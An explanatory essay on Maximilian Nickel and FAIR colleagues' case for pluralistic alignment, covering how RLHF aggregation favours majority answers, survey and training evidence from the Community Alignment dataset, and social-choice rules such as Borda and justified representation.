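# Maximilian Nickel's case for pluralistic rather than single aggregate alignment targets

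## The single averaged target, its alternatives and Nickel's part in the debate

Maximilian Nickel is a machine-learning researcher at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. He and colleagues there have written about the difficulty of building a chatbot for the general public when users want different things from it. Alignment is a stage of training that moves a language model towards some target behaviour. Developers usually choose a single aggregate target, pooling many people's judgements into one score and training the model to satisfy that score for everybody. Pluralistic alignment instead tries to design models that serve or represent people whose values differ. Nickel has contributed mostly evidence and tools, and the central claim is that a model cannot learn what different people prefer from data that never gave them the chance to show it.

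### How many judgements become one score

Training of this kind starts with a preference dataset. Annotators read a prompt and several candidate answers (rarely more than four), usually written by a language model, and mark the one they like best. Engineers then train a second model, called a reward model, to score the chosen answers above the others. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some later methods, such as direct preference optimisation, drop the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons.

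*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats the procedure as a series of design choices about how developers elicit judgements, aggregate them, generalise beyond the data and turn the result into behaviour. The aggregation is easy to overlook because it happens during curve-fitting, without a vote.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that contains most of Nickel's case, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one about healing taking time. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of people prefer the secular reply and 40% the spiritual one.

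The standard reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, a rule from the statistics of paired comparisons. It makes the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their scores, r(A) − r(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Reproducing a 60% preference requires a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, so the secular reply is slightly ahead.

The next stage widens that small lead. Training maximises the language model's score minus a penalty for straying from the original model. The penalty is a coefficient, β, times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If the original model gave both replies equally often and β is 0.1, the odds in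 favour of the secular reply become e^(0.405/0.1), or 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1. The trained model therefore gives the secular reply, which had a 60% majority, roughly 98% of the time.

Real training only approximates this optimum, and the figure depends on β. At β = 1 the model would split its replies 60 to 40, matching the population. At β = 0.5 the secular share would be 69%, and as β approaches zero the spiritual share does too. Engineers include the penalty to stop the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, but in this example it also affects how often the model gives the reply that 40% of people prefer. The result also depends on the original model. If that model had already favoured the secular reply nine times in ten, training at β = 0.1 would raise the secular share to 99.8%.

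Information is also lost earlier, because the reward model cannot distinguish a divided public from an undecided one. The score gap would also be 0.405 if people did not disagree with each other but each person wavered, picking the secular reply six times in ten. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object to RLHF on this ground in *Position*, a roadmap for pluralistic alignment. They argue that RLHF fits the model to an "average" preference and so treats human variation as noise when it is signal. Often the data could not support finer distinctions. Anthropic's widely used dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness holds 169,352 comparisons in pooled form only, and 28 of its 115 annotators supplied most of the labels.

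There is a case for averaging when a single reply must go to a stranger. The secular reply is the better choice because it suits 60% of people, while the other suits 40%. But the average doesn't show that the same 40% get a reply that doesn't suit them every time the question comes up.

### Three other targets

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three things that a pluralistic model might do, and the grieving user shows how far apart they are.

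Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a set or in one combined reply. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Developers may add further restrictions, for example for safety. The spiritual reply qualifies because 40% support it, so the model would mention that many people rely on their faith and that others find time and company help most. Sorensen and colleagues think this approach is most useful for giving advice, where a confident one-sided answer can sway a user's judgement. They also warn of false balance if the range of reasonable answers is badly chosen. A list of perspectives may also give little comfort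 to someone in mourning.

A steerable model gives a reply that faithfully reflects a stated attribute, such as a value, a culture or a school of thought. It writes the spiritual reply if told that the user is religious, and the secular one if told that the user is not. Everyone can get what they want, provided the model knows who is asking. But the user in the example has typed one short sentence and disclosed nothing. The definition doesn't cover what the model should do then, so a developer still needs a default and again has to decide whether to aim for the average.

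Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as the population does. It would produce the secular reply 60% of the time and the spiritual one 40%, at random. A user drawn at random and seeking consolation would receive the kind of reply they prefer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, compared with 60% from a model that is always secular. The proportional model therefore serves the minority better but the average user worse. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this target for other work: simulating populations, piloting surveys and studying what a society thinks. It also requires a population to copy, and they ask which one a general-purpose chatbot would use.

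The developer therefore has to choose, and the choice depends on what the model is for. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence, from their own and others' experiments, that standard alignment may reduce distributional pluralism, as one would expect from the arithmetic above. A model that lacks distributional pluralism may still have the other two kinds. For example, a chatbot that gives the secular reply 98% of the time by default might still switch readily when a user mentions church.

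Two years on, researchers have taken up the three targets unevenly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and found 29 that named both a pluralistic objective and a measurable group of people to compare the model with. Some covered more than one objective or group, so the review counted 38 entries, of which 18 were for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton. These counts come from one search protocol and are not a census of the field. All four Overton entries compared the model with a whole population, and none tested whether a model covers the views found within a particular country or subgroup.

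Wu and Bodhwani's main addition is that second element, which specifies whose preferences define success. They show why it matters with two groups of equal size, one of which prefers option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences gets both badly wrong but still exactly matches the overall rate of 50%. Anyone who says that a model "represents the public" therefore has to specify the level, such as each group or the population as a whole.

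They also give a test for each target. For Overton pluralism, they measure coverage, the share of people's views that the model includes, and validity, the share of the model's views that people actually hold. A reply to the grieving user that offered the secular view, the spiritual view and a third that nobody holds would score 100% on coverage and 67% on validity. For distributional pluralism, they compare frequencies, for instance by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The averaged model splits 98 to 2 and the population splits 60 to 40, so the distance between them is 0.38.

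Steering has to be judged against the group's actual preferences, because a model can respond strongly to a label and still be wrong about the people it describes. Suppose 90% of religious users want the spiritual reply, but the averaged model gives it to 2% of them by default, a distance of 0.88. If the word "religious" makes the model give the spiritual reply every time, the distance falls to 0.10, a great improvement. The remaining distance comes from the 10% of religious users who wanted the secular reply and now get the spiritual one.

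All of this assumes that somebody knows what people prefer. Wu and Bodhwani point out that annotators cannot select a view that is missing from the candidate answers, and cite Nickel's dataset as their example.

### Nickel's route into the debate

Nickel came to the subject from the study of networks. He worked at Siemens Corporate Technology from 2010 to 2013 while working on a doctorate at the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, then held a postdoctoral fellowship at MIT. Meta AI describes his research as geometric methods for learning from relational knowledge, or data about how things connect. Nickel says he is a research scientist at FAIR, where he has been since 2016, and has also served as a research manager and as area lead for machine learning and society. His listed interests now include how AI interacts with the social systems around it.

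Nickel comes nearest to setting out a personal programme in *Towards Social Foundations of AI*, a talk he gave in the University of Chicago's data science series in November 2024, when he led FAIR's AI & Society team. He argued that AI systems learn from social systems and also act back on them, so even the basic methods of machine learning may not be valid, and he called for new theoretical foundations for the field. The talk proposes a cooperative approach to collecting data but does not argue for pluralistic alignment. The case for that has to come from the papers, which differ in subject and in how much of the work is Nickel's alone.

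- Nickel (2024), in *No Free Delivery Service*, his only solo paper of the three, proves that data gathered passively from a complex social system cannot, under minimal assumptions, validate a model for most of that system. Pluralistic alignment is not its topic, though it suggests involving the public in data collection as one remedy.
- Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, released in March of that year, bring a fairness condition from voting theory to the ranking of online comments, so that sizeable groups with a shared view do not disappear from the top of the page. Manon Revel and Smitha Milli are equal first authors and Nickel is the last of five. The paper is about comments, not chatbots.
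- The dataset paper by Zhang and colleagues first appeared in July 2025. It combines a survey of 15,000 people, a set of training experiments and the release of Community Alignment, an open preference dataset. Lily Hong Zhang and Milli are equal first authors, and Nickel is the last of fifteen.

Machine learning papers usually list the senior researcher last. That person may have set the project's direction, supervised it or both, but readers cannot tell from an author list who contributed which idea. Milli, who has a leading place on both 2025 papers, names pluralistic alignment as a research focus in a profile for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies. "Nickel's case" is therefore shorthand for a position that a group at Meta worked out together.

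The group's position is also more modest than some in the same literature. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls training on aggregated preferences "a temporary solution" and attributes its failings to the impossibility of combining preferences in a principled way. It argues that each user should have a model that adapts to them, within universal standards. Zhang and colleagues mention personalisation, voting-style rules for combining preferences and the matching of distributions as different strategies for pluralistic alignment, but do not choose among them. Their argument concerns an earlier step, the collection of preferences. Each strategy depends on learning that some people want the spiritual reply and others the secular one. If the original model hardly ever writes the spiritual reply, annotators will never get to compare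 the two, and no later stage of training can recover the preference.

Zhang and colleagues claim only that better candidates and broader data would remove that obstacle. They call the ability to learn diverse preferences "an important intermediate step for pluralistic alignment". When discussing the work's wider effects, they add that they are not recommending that models steer to "any and all preferences as the end goal".

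## Survey and experimental evidence that people differ more than models do

The spiritual reply to the grieving user is one invented case. To show that the problem is general, Zhang and colleagues had to measure, on the same scale, which answers people pick when they have a real choice and which answers models write by default.

### What 15,000 people chose

The scale comes from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who found two main axes of variation in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One axis runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones (reason, individual autonomy, acceptance of social change). The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance, environmental protection and a say in decisions. Zhang and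 colleagues first ran a pilot with about 200 people in each of five countries. The pilot also covered gender roles and individualism versus collectivism, but the Inglehart-Welzel axes separated people's preferences best.

For the main survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the country's population by age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched by race. The researchers put together 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips, a wedding toast or help talking to one's mother. Each participant saw 20 prompts at random and picked a favourite from four short answers to each. Three of the answers lay along one value dimension, one at each pole and one balanced between them. The fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Llama also wrote the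 other three, following instructions, and the researchers selected and labelled them. In 70% of the answer sets, the dimension was one of the two Inglehart-Welzel axes.

A secular-rational or self-expression choice counted as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5 and a traditional or survival choice as 0. A person's score on each axis was the average of their choices on that axis. In every country, the scores centered around the balanced point but spread widely, with a substantial share of people in each of the four quadrants.

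The five national distributions looked much alike, even though countries are known to differ on these axes. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the prompts are the reason. The World Values Survey asks about God, abortion and national pride, while their participants judged travel tips and help with writing. If so, a developer who trained one averaged model per country would leave most of this disagreement unaddressed, because it is among people in the same country.

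The scores exclude every choice of the default Llama answer, because that answer usually fell on the secular-rational or self-expression side and including it would have given one side two of the four options. People chose the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected by chance. This is some support for the averaged target, at least for Americans, who chose the ordinary product of alignment training more often than the three alternatives combined. When the researchers put these choices back, the scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people in every country still scored on the survival side, and the traditional to secular-rational axis stayed balanced.

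Leaving the default out also makes each person's score depend on very few choices. A typical American saw about 14 prompts on the two axes, or seven per axis if they divided evenly. Removing 61% of those leaves about three. With so few choices, even a country of identical, undecided people would look varied. If each person picked at random among the curated answers three times, they would have a 10/27 (37%) chance of landing on the traditional side, the same chance of landing on the secular side, and a 26% chance of landing in the middle.

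*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the survey, provides better evidence that the differences are stable. The researchers used Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected after the survey, and estimated from a few of each annotator's choices how much that person cared about particular features of an answer. These estimates improved predictions of the same person's other choices, which would not happen if everyone were just wavering. Some of the features are stylistic, such as the use of paragraphs or bullet points, so some of the stable variation may have little to do with values.

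### What 21 models wrote

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 commercial and open models and let them answer freely. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one from the survey and classified which way it leaned. The judge matched the researchers' hand labels 80–84% of the time for the traditional axis and 88–91% for the survival axis, depending on the language. The researchers repeated the exercise 20 times per model at a temperature of one, which leaves considerable randomness in word choice.

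In English, almost every score fell in the quadrant that combines secular-rational and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues call this an algorithmic monoculture, a term that originally described many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. They use it more loosely for different models that produce the same kind of output. The lean toward these values was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models left that quadrant. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, for example, a small Llama model stressed inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but free access, accuracy and saved time in Hindi.

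The study's best-known figure is that the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preference scores. The researchers took the lowest model score on each axis and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. This method is generous to the models, because the least secular model sets one boundary and the least self-expressive model sets the other. The remaining 59% of people don't necessarily dislike what chatbots write, since someone who chose the default answer 15 times out of 20 could still fall outside the boundary because of the other five choices.

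Chance could also produce a figure close to 41%. If the models' lowest scores were exactly 0.5 on both axes, and people chose at random three times on each, about 63% of people would score 0.5 or more on any one axis, and 40% would on both. The 41% is therefore weak evidence about how many people hold settled values missing from models' answers. Stronger evidence comes from a simpler comparison. Once the default is set aside, people pick traditional answers about as often as secular ones, while models hardly ever write traditional ones.

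Any such comparison depends on the baseline. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) re-examined earlier findings that models agree with each other more than their accuracy would predict. Their data included 72 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When they also accounted for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. The result also depended on which models were included. OpenAI's models seemed unusually similar only when the analysis included models from other developers. These questions had right answers, so the numbers do not apply to values. But Jo and colleagues add that using a human baseline requires the analyst to choose a reference population and a notion of diversity. Zhang and colleagues chose five national publics, two axes and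 a set of balanced answers. If those answers leaned slightly traditional, every model would look more secular.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) addresses the separate question of whether monoculture does harm. It defends monoculture against several objections in fields such as hiring and lending, where one algorithm might make every decision. It accepts that there are informational reasons to use several algorithms, provided that each is as good as the single one. The worry about chatbots is also about information, specifically what annotators' choices can reveal.

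The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the newest. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on models from late 2026, so the 41% figure applies to an earlier generation.

### Four versions of the same answer

Suppose a model gives the spiritual reply 2% of the time, like the averaged model in the earlier example. Developers usually draw the candidate answers independently, a method known as temperature sampling, so four draws contain at least one spiritual reply with probability 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. In the other 92% of cases, an annotator who wants that reply has to choose among secular ones, and the dataset records a secular preference. Drawing one answer from each of four different models does not help if each gives the spiritual reply 2% of the time, because the probability is still about 8%.

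When Zhang and colleagues tested models on everyday prompts, only 15% of four-answer sets, averaged across models, included an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Changing the temperature made no consistent difference, because it varies the words more than the values. When told "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o cheerfully agreed in all four samples and asked in nearly the same words what was on the user's mind.

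The proposed remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. A single instruction can be enough to do this. The researchers asked a model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values", without naming any values. Because the earlier responses are in the model's context when it writes the later ones, it can avoid repeating them. GPT-4o now gave the procrastinator four different replies, including a suggestion to work for just five minutes and a defence of slowing down to enjoy a conversation.

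Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values rose from 30% to 53%. To reach 60% with independent draws, a model would have to write a traditional answer about one time in five. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, separately found that asking for several answers in one pass, or one after another with the earlier ones visible, gave more variety than independent sampling at comparable quality. They measured variety in wording and computation, not in values.

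The method works only if the model can already write the missing answers. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, offer some evidence that it often can. They had a model guess how a group, such as the people of one country, would answer a set of survey questions, and kept the guesses that best predicted one another. Used as examples in a prompt, these guesses steered Llama 3.1 70B about as well as real survey answers did. On a test of opinions by country, Llama predicted the most common answer 71.7% of the time with the guesses and 71.2% with the real answers. Accuracy rose substantially for Turkey and Jordan, showed no significant gain for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil.

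### Whether training can use the extra variety

More varied candidates are useful only if a model trained on people's choices among them learns something new. Zhang and colleagues tested this with prompts from PRISM, a 2024 preference dataset whose 1,500 annotators discussed values and contested topics with chatbots. They built three versions, with the same prompts but different candidate answers:

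- four independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B
- the original PRISM answers, sampled independently from 21 older models
- four negatively correlated answers from Llama 3.3 70B

A GPT-4o judge, rather than a human, chose among the answers. It simulated an annotator who always preferred, say, the more traditional one. The researchers then tried four ways of steering two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, towards each of the four values. The lightest method put ten of the judge's choices into the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the chosen answers. The other two methods started from the fine-tuned model and added either direct preference optimisation (DPO) or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The judge then compared the steered model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means steering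 made no difference.

These are the win rates for DPO:

| Target value | Llama model | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 8B | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Traditional | 70B | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Survival | 8B | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Survival | 70B | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 8B | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
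| Self-expression | 70B | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Secular-rational | 8B | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Secular-rational | 70B | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |

The new sampling gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was steering the 8B model towards survival values with examples in the prompt. Its win rate was 42.8%, against 49.4% with the answers from 21 models, so the examples pushed it away from the target. Zhang and colleagues describe the fine-tuning results as win rates of around 70–90%, but seven of the 24 fall below 70%. Five of those are for secular-rational values, where GRPO on the larger model reached only 54.6%. Models' existing preference for these values doesn't seem enough to explain the small improvement, because models also favour self-expression, which had the highest win rate of all.

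The fairest comparison is between the two datasets that Llama 3.3 70B generated, since they differ only in sampling. The PRISM answers were shorter and came from older models, which may partly explain their lower win rates. Even so, GRPO training on them brought the 8B model to 65.0% on survival values.

Some of the GRPO results should also be read with caution, because the researchers often had to use a larger penalty for straying from the original model when they trained on independent samples. The larger penalty kept the model from collapsing into refusals, but it also holds the win rate down. For traditional values on the 8B model, however, the penalty was the same for both Llama-written datasets, and the win rate still rose from 51.2% to 82.7%.

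Because the judge both labelled the training data and scored the results, a steered model could win by learning the judge's quirks. Zhang and colleagues reply that this does not affect their main question, which is whether training can pick up a given set of preferences from a set of candidates. The judge's preferences serve as well as anyone's for that purpose, and training on independent samples mostly failed to pick up even those. This is a good defence of the negative result but a weaker one of the positive result, since no human with traditional or survival values confirmed that the steered answers were better. The judge's instructions also link survival values to an ethnocentric outlook and low tolerance, which someone who wants practical advice about money may not share.

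Zhang and colleagues concede that their positive result is the weaker of the two, because it covers only two axes.

### The Community Alignment dataset

They then used the method with real people to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. A second round of recruitment in autumn 2025 raised the total from almost 200,000, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. Annotators followed their own opinions rather than a rubric and explained 44% of their choices in writing. In the first turn of each conversation, they saw three negatively correlated answers and one default answer, all from Llama 3.3 70B.

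At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas PRISM has one annotator per prompt. Having several judgments of the same prompt lets researchers see a 60–40 split directly instead of inferring it from a pooled score. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. The additional conversations help distinguish a person with firm preferences from one who wavers.

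The annotators are less representative than the survey sample. All of them needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the vendor checked written explanations in English. Half of the French annotators had at least some graduate education, and only 8% of the Americans had gone no further than secondary school. People over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. The researchers therefore selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance it by education and did not try to do so by politics.

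The instructions for generating the shared prompts also ruled out politics, physical health, mental or emotional health, and human and civil rights, so a prompt such as "I'm struggling with a loss" would probably not have qualified. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but the shared prompts are the ones designed to show how people disagree about the same question. The dataset therefore has the least evidence about disagreement on topics where it may matter most.

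Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found the education gap in small reward models trained on the balanced English part of the data, with different annotators held out each time. The models were much worse at predicting the unseen choices of people with at most a secondary education. These people's English and topics did not differ noticeably from other annotators', but almost all of them had joined in the second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues treat the effect as an artefact of how the data was gathered. It could also mean that less educated people want different answers, but the two explanations are hard to separate because education and recruitment round overlap. Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the candidate answers differed only subtly, probably because one model wrote them all. Asking a model for diverse values produces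 more varied answers than independent sampling, but they still share that model's style.

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, compared Community Alignment with their own dataset, which they generated from answers to an international values survey. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on each and compared the resulting models with national profiles from a study of middle managers. Community Alignment brought the model moderately closer to India's profile and no closer to Brazil's. Human evaluators in India chose the PLURAL-trained model's answers as more typical of their country with a probability of 0.62, while in Brazil the probability was 0.52, indistinguishable from chance. Agarwal and colleagues argue that Community Alignment mostly records preferences between generic answers, not the values behind them. But their test measures movement towards a national average, so a dataset could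 capture the disagreements among Brazilians well and still fail it. The five-country survey had also found little difference between nations on everyday prompts.

Agarwal and colleagues' other finding suggests that better candidates may not solve the problem, because training can remove most of the differences in the data. PLURAL preserves much of the difference between countries, but the models they trained on it with DPO kept only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles. Supervised fine-tuning kept 30%.

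## What theory says about combining preferences, defining groups and collecting enough data

More varied candidate answers let people show that they disagree, but training one model on their choices still requires combining them. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules for doing this, including voting systems. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that the theory should guide alignment when human feedback is diverse. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, as an implicit rule for aggregating preferences, so a developer who chooses a loss function is also choosing how to combine people's preferences.

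### The voting rule inside preference training

For the Bradley-Terry reward model, the voting system is the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative candidate answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof that a reward model that fits the data as well as possible ranks answers by Borda score. In such a model, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and the predicted rate always rises with the answer's reward. According to the survey, the idea goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments, and Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF in 2024. The result matters most when annotators differ in ways that nobody recorded, because the pooled data then contains only the overall win rates.

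Suppose ten people compare four wedding toasts: a funny one, a plain one, a Christian blessing and a Hindu blessing. Six people like the funny toast best and the plain one next. Two prefer the Christian blessing and two the Hindu one, and all four rank the plain toast second and the funny one last. The funny toast beats each of the others 6–4, so its Borda score is 60%. The plain toast loses to the funny one 4–6 but beats each blessing 8–2, which averages 67%. Training would give the highest reward to a toast that is nobody's favourite. Critics of the Borda count have long complained that it favours bland options, though its supporters consider such options a reasonable compromise.

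Now suppose the language model never writes blessings. Only two toasts are left, and the funny one wins 6–4, so the result has flipped even though nobody has changed their mind. A narrow set of candidates can therefore change which of the remaining answers wins, as well as hide what a minority wants. Similarly, adding a slightly reworded version of one answer can shift the rewards of the others, and language models produce such rewordings all the time. The survey describes a remedy that gives less weight to answers in crowded parts of the pool, but somebody still has to decide which answers count as alike.

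The match with the Borda count is exact only if comparisons are unlimited and every answer can have any score. Real reward models score all answers with one shared set of parameters, which can break even basic guarantees. Theorists have constructed cases in which every annotator prefers one answer to another, but the trained model ranks them the other way round.

A recent result also favours Borda. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) divide the average benefit people would get from the best option by the average they get from the winner. They assume that people choose with some randomness and rate each option's benefit between 0 and 1. In a large population, the ratio for Borda is then at most b(1 + e^−b)/(1 − e^−b), where b rises as choices become less random. At b = 1 the limit is about 2.2, so the winner delivers at least 46% of the best possible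 average, however many options there are. At b = 5 Borda guarantees only about 20%. Randomness helps because people with mild preferences choose less consistently, so the votes partly reflect how strongly people feel.

This is a respectable defence of a single aggregate target, although the guarantee concerns only the average.

### One answer or a representative set

An obvious objection to pluralistic alignment is that it doesn't avoid any of these problems. A steerable model still needs a default, and a model that offers several views needs a rule for choosing them. Some policies, such as when to refuse a request, may have to be the same for everyone.

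The objection is correct, and a better voting rule doesn't necessarily help the minority. One alternative in the survey is the maximal lottery, which picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other way of choosing beats it on average in head-to-head votes. It is useful when majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. But if one answer beats every other, the lottery always picks it, so with a 60–40 split between two answers, the 40% would never get theirs.

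Choosing several answers instead of one makes proportional representation possible. Revel and colleagues imagine a committee with ten places, where 60 people approve one set of ten candidates and 40 people approve a different ten. If the places go to the candidates with the most approvals, the majority gets all ten. Choosing six from the first set and four from the second also aggregates preferences, but it does so proportionally and gives everyone somebody they approve of.

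Their own condition, justified representation, is a weaker kind of proportionality. When k items are chosen for n people, every group of at least n/k people who all approve some common item must include at least one person who approves a chosen item. The condition also applies to the people left over, so it rules out leaving n/k people with nothing they approve when the same item would have satisfied them all.

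How well this reply meets the objection depends on how many answers the model offers. With only one answer, n/k is the whole population, so a single default answer protects no minority. With two answers, a group needs half the population, so a 40% minority is protected only if the model offers at least three.

### Who defines the groups

Under justified representation, groups emerge from what people approve, so nobody has to list them in advance. Revel and colleagues give an example with six users, three red and three blue, and three places at the top of a comment section. The platform ranks comments by diverse approval, which favours comments that both colours like. One red user and one blue user approve all three winning comments, and the other four approve none. The two remaining red users both like another comment, and the two remaining blue users both like a different one. Each pair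 meets the threshold of two people (six users divided by three places), so each must be represented. The platform can do this with two places and give the third to a comment with support from both sides.

The colours affect the ranking in this example, but the condition would identify the same pairs without them. So a platform need not guess its users' race, religion or politics, and the relevant groups can change with the subject. For example, a discussion of New York City's budget divides people differently from one about a basketball game.

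Meeting this condition may force a platform to leave out some comments that score well on its usual measure, such as popularity or civility. Revel and colleagues define the price of the condition as the best total score without it divided by the best total score with it. If the platform has k places for comments, and users fall into g groups that each have a comment all their members approve, the price is at most k/(k − g). To prove this, they reserve one place for each group's comment, so that every user approves at least one, and fill the other k − g places with the highest-scoring comments. With eight places and two groups, the limit is 8/6, or about 1.33, so the platform can keep at least three-quarters of its score. With seven groups, the limit is 8. If opinions don't cluster at all, the price can reach k when scores depend on approvals, and has no upper limit when scores depend only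 on a comment's text.

The researchers tested this on comments about campus protests and the right to assemble, collected from Americans in summer 2024. Each of the ten questions had eight places for comments, and most had about 300 participants. The researchers ranked the comments by number of approvals, by approval across left, centre and right, and by the Perspective API, a set of Google text classifiers that here scored qualities such as compassion and reasoning.

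| Ranking method | Questions meeting the condition unaided | Participants with no approved comment, before | After | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 3 of 10 | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Approval across political groups | 5 of 10 | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Perspective API | 10 of 10 | 5% | 2% | 1.12 |

The last price is the average of the ten published figures, although the paper's text gives 1.18. The prices are small with either figure. At most two comments were enough to satisfy the condition on any question, which suggests that opinions did cluster. The text classifier met the condition every time without using any votes. The method designed to bridge political groups failed on half the questions, so a ranking that bridges the groups its designers had in mind can still miss others.

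These results use partly inferred data, because each participant voted on only a few comments and the polling platform's software predicted their other votes. The researchers also reranked old comments and did not show the new rankings to anyone.

The same condition could apply to a chatbot's list of answers or the candidates shown to annotators, though the paper trains no models. The condition would still leave some people out. With eight places, a group with 10% of the users falls below the 12.5% threshold. Even a large group gets nothing if no available item suits it, because its members have no approved item in common. Justified representation therefore can't make up for a model that never writes the answers some people want.

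*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) instead fixes the communities in advance. It has 12,149 test items from 6,919 communities on Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums. GPT-4o summarised each forum's values from its 50 most upvoted posts. Other models then used these profiles to predict, for example, which of about four comments the community liked best. The most accurate of 17 models was right 40% of the time, and accuracy was lower for smaller communities.

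Fixed communities give a developer a specific group to train for, and pooling members' data is cheaper than building a model for each person. But a profile based on the most upvoted posts mainly describes the members whose posts get the most votes. The forums may also differ more in topic than in values. GPT-4o was asked to identify communities from their voting patterns, and it kept 92% of its accuracy after the researchers removed the votes.

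Letting groups emerge from approvals avoids these problems, but someone must still decide whose approvals count. Revel and colleagues ask whether a platform should include all its users or only those who saw the post, and expect the answer to vary. For a chatbot with users in many countries, this choice could determine which groups reach the threshold.

### Whether anyone can collect enough data

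All these methods need to know what people prefer. Nickel's 2024 solo paper gives a reason to doubt that ordinary data can show it.

Users' film preferences can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. A recommender system has only the ratings that people happened to give and must predict the rest. Developers usually test it by hiding some known ratings and checking its predictions against them. Nickel calls this kind of data passive because the developer doesn't control who rates what. A few users and films typically account for much of the data, while most have very little.

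Whether the test works depends on how complex people's tastes are. Nickel measures this by the rank of the table, roughly the number of independent factors needed to explain all the preferences in it. Suppose there are three factors, such as humour, violence and romance, and a user has rated two films. That gives two equations with three unknowns, so infinitely many sets of tastes fit the ratings perfectly but predict different ratings for other films. Hiding some of the known ratings doesn't show which set is right, because they all fit those ratings too. In general, a valid test at rank k requires every user and film to be in the k-core, the part of the table that remains after repeatedly removing any user or film with fewer than k ratings.

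The k-core can shrink quickly as the rank rises. In a calculation based on Book-Crossing, a dataset of book ratings, testing could be valid for every user at rank 8, but for at most 59% at rank 10, 11% at rank 20 and 0.2% at rank 100. Collecting more data in the same way mostly adds ratings for items that already have many. For an illustrative system with ten million items, Nickel calculates that reaching a randomly chosen item once would take at least 2 × 10²¹ observations on average.

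The burden also differs between groups. In MovieLens, a standard set of film ratings, testing at rank 60 would be valid for 67% of technicians but only 14% of homemakers, if both groups' tastes are equally complex. A system could therefore pass its test without anyone knowing how well it serves most homemakers.

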